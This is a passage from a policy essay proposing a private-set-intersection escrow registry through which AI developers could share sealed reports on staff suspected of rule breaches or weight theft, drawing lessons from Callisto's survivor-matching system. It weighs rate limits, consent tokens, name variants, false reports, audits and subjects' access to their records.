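Callisto's first version, for individual colleges, had no such cryptography. It sent both reports to the college once two students had named the same person, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. Callisto reported that in the 2017–18 academic year, 15 per cent of the records students placed in escrow had a match.

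The encrypted version, Callisto Vault, opened in October 2023 to anyone in the United States with a college email address, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026). Lawyers rather than colleges now read the matched reports. Callisto's *Our Impact* mentions accounts in 49 states and some matches among three or more survivors, but gives no totals, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works.

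Running such a system costs far more than the computing alone. In September 2024, Callisto announced that it needed $1 million, a year's operating costs, to avoid closing. It stopped accepting new accounts and warned that it would have to delete its data if it dissolved. Donors responded, and its board voted to continue. Leading AI developers could easily afford this, but they would need to agree beforehand what happens to the sealed reports if the firms lose interest.

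An AI registry would also be less likely than Callisto to find a second report about the same person, because a spy who copies a model's weights at one developer has no need to do it again at another. Callisto's designers cite an estimate, which other researchers dispute, that repeat offenders commit about 90 per cent of college sexual assaults and average six each.

### Searches for people who never applied

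Private matching could help a dishonest member search for people who are not its candidates, because the operator cannot see whom the member is searching for. Rate limits would slow this down, and Rajan and colleagues planned them for Callisto's key servers. If each member could make 20 searches a day, checking a rival's 5,000 staff would take 250 days, even if the member knew every date of birth, and an auditor would have time to notice. But a foreign intelligence service that controlled a small member firm might care about only ten people, and could check them all in one day.

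A consent token would work better. Before applying to Birch, Novak shows an independent identity checker her passport and signed authorisation. The checker, rather than Birch, chooses the exponent 3, uses it to turn her 4 into 18, and signs the 18. Novak gives Birch the signed number and the exponent. The operator answers queries only about signed numbers, and only once for each.

The operator still doesn't know whom the 18 represents, and the checker doesn't know which developer the candidate is applying to. An auditor who can see both sets of records can confirm that each search was for a candidate who had agreed to it. This largely solves the fishing problem, as long as the checker is honest and doesn't share its records with the operator.

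### Spellings and mistaken identity

Encrypted matching normally requires identical spelling, so Novak and Nováková would produce unrelated numbers and fail to match. Transliteration causes the same problem, because one Arabic first name can appear as Abdulrahman or Abd al-Rahman, and one Chinese surname as Zhang or Cheung.

Callisto's users identify a person by email address, phone number or social media page rather than by name, and one shared identifier is enough for a match. AI developers could do the same with passport numbers and personal email addresses, and the identity checker could issue a token for every spelling of a candidate's name in their documents. That would match most honest candidates, but not someone with a second set of identity documents.

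Cryptographers are also working on matching entries that are similar but not identical, as in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026). Looser matching would catch more variant spellings, but it would also wrongly match more people with similar names. The designers of the 2018 escrow chose exact matching partly because a false match could open a sealed report too early.

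Encryption also makes mistaken identity harder to correct. An operator that can read its records can compare photographs before telling Birch about a match. When encryption hides whom Birch is asking about, Birch and Alder have to compare the photographs themselves, and Alder then learns that Birch may be hiring Novak.

### What a match does to the candidate

Birch learns from a match only that a record exists, but that may be enough for it to reject Novak. Keeping the details encrypted protects Alder's secrets but doesn't help Novak. It may even hurt her chances, since Birch might imagine something more serious than 600 copied files.

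Tokens and rate limits don't help here, because Birch's search was legitimate. An audit of Birch's rejections would come too late for the first people Birch turned away. Novak would have a better defence if she could use a token to look herself up before applying anywhere. She could then dispute the record, or explain it to Birch, before the match appeared.

### False reports that nobody can read

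The entry standard proposed earlier would require Alder to document a specific breach of a written rule. If the report is sealed, the operator can't check that Alder has done so, and Alder could deposit gossip about everyone who leaves. A digital signature proves that Alder wrote the report, but not that it is true. Kuykendall and colleagues accept that cryptography cannot prevent false accusations, and rely on tracing them afterwards as a deterrent.

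Audits can do more if Alder keeps a readable copy of each report with its evidence and deposits a hash of the whole file when it seals the report. An auditor could later read a sample of the files at Alder's office and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten them. Hashing suits this purpose because a long report containing some random characters, unlike a name, is practically impossible to guess from its hash.

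False reports can also be used to find out whether someone else has reported the same person. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own details into Callisto, so its lawyers begin by verifying each report. In a registry, a member firm under a foreign state's influence could file a false report on one of that state's agents. If the escrow opened, the firm would know that another developer suspected the agent.

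A reviewer who examined both reports before telling either firm might spot a crude fake. A careful fake could still get through, and the agent would already have been warned by the time an auditor traced it. Requiring three reports instead of two would make the trick harder, but the escrow would miss even more real agents.

### Showing someone a sealed record

Callisto's designers prevented its staff from decrypting survivors' reports so that a court order to the organisation would produce nothing readable. A registry that has to show people their records would need nearly the opposite design, one that lets it produce readable records.

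The escrow could lock a second copy of each report with a key split between two outside reviewers, who would open it only if the subject asked. Novak could then see and dispute what Alder wrote. But a court could order the reviewers to open the report, a thief could try to steal both halves of the key, and a spy could ask to see their own report. Audits, rate limits and consent tokens would not remove this conflict between letting subjects see their reports and keeping the reports secret. The developers would have to decide whether to accept an escrow in which subjects can have their reports opened.
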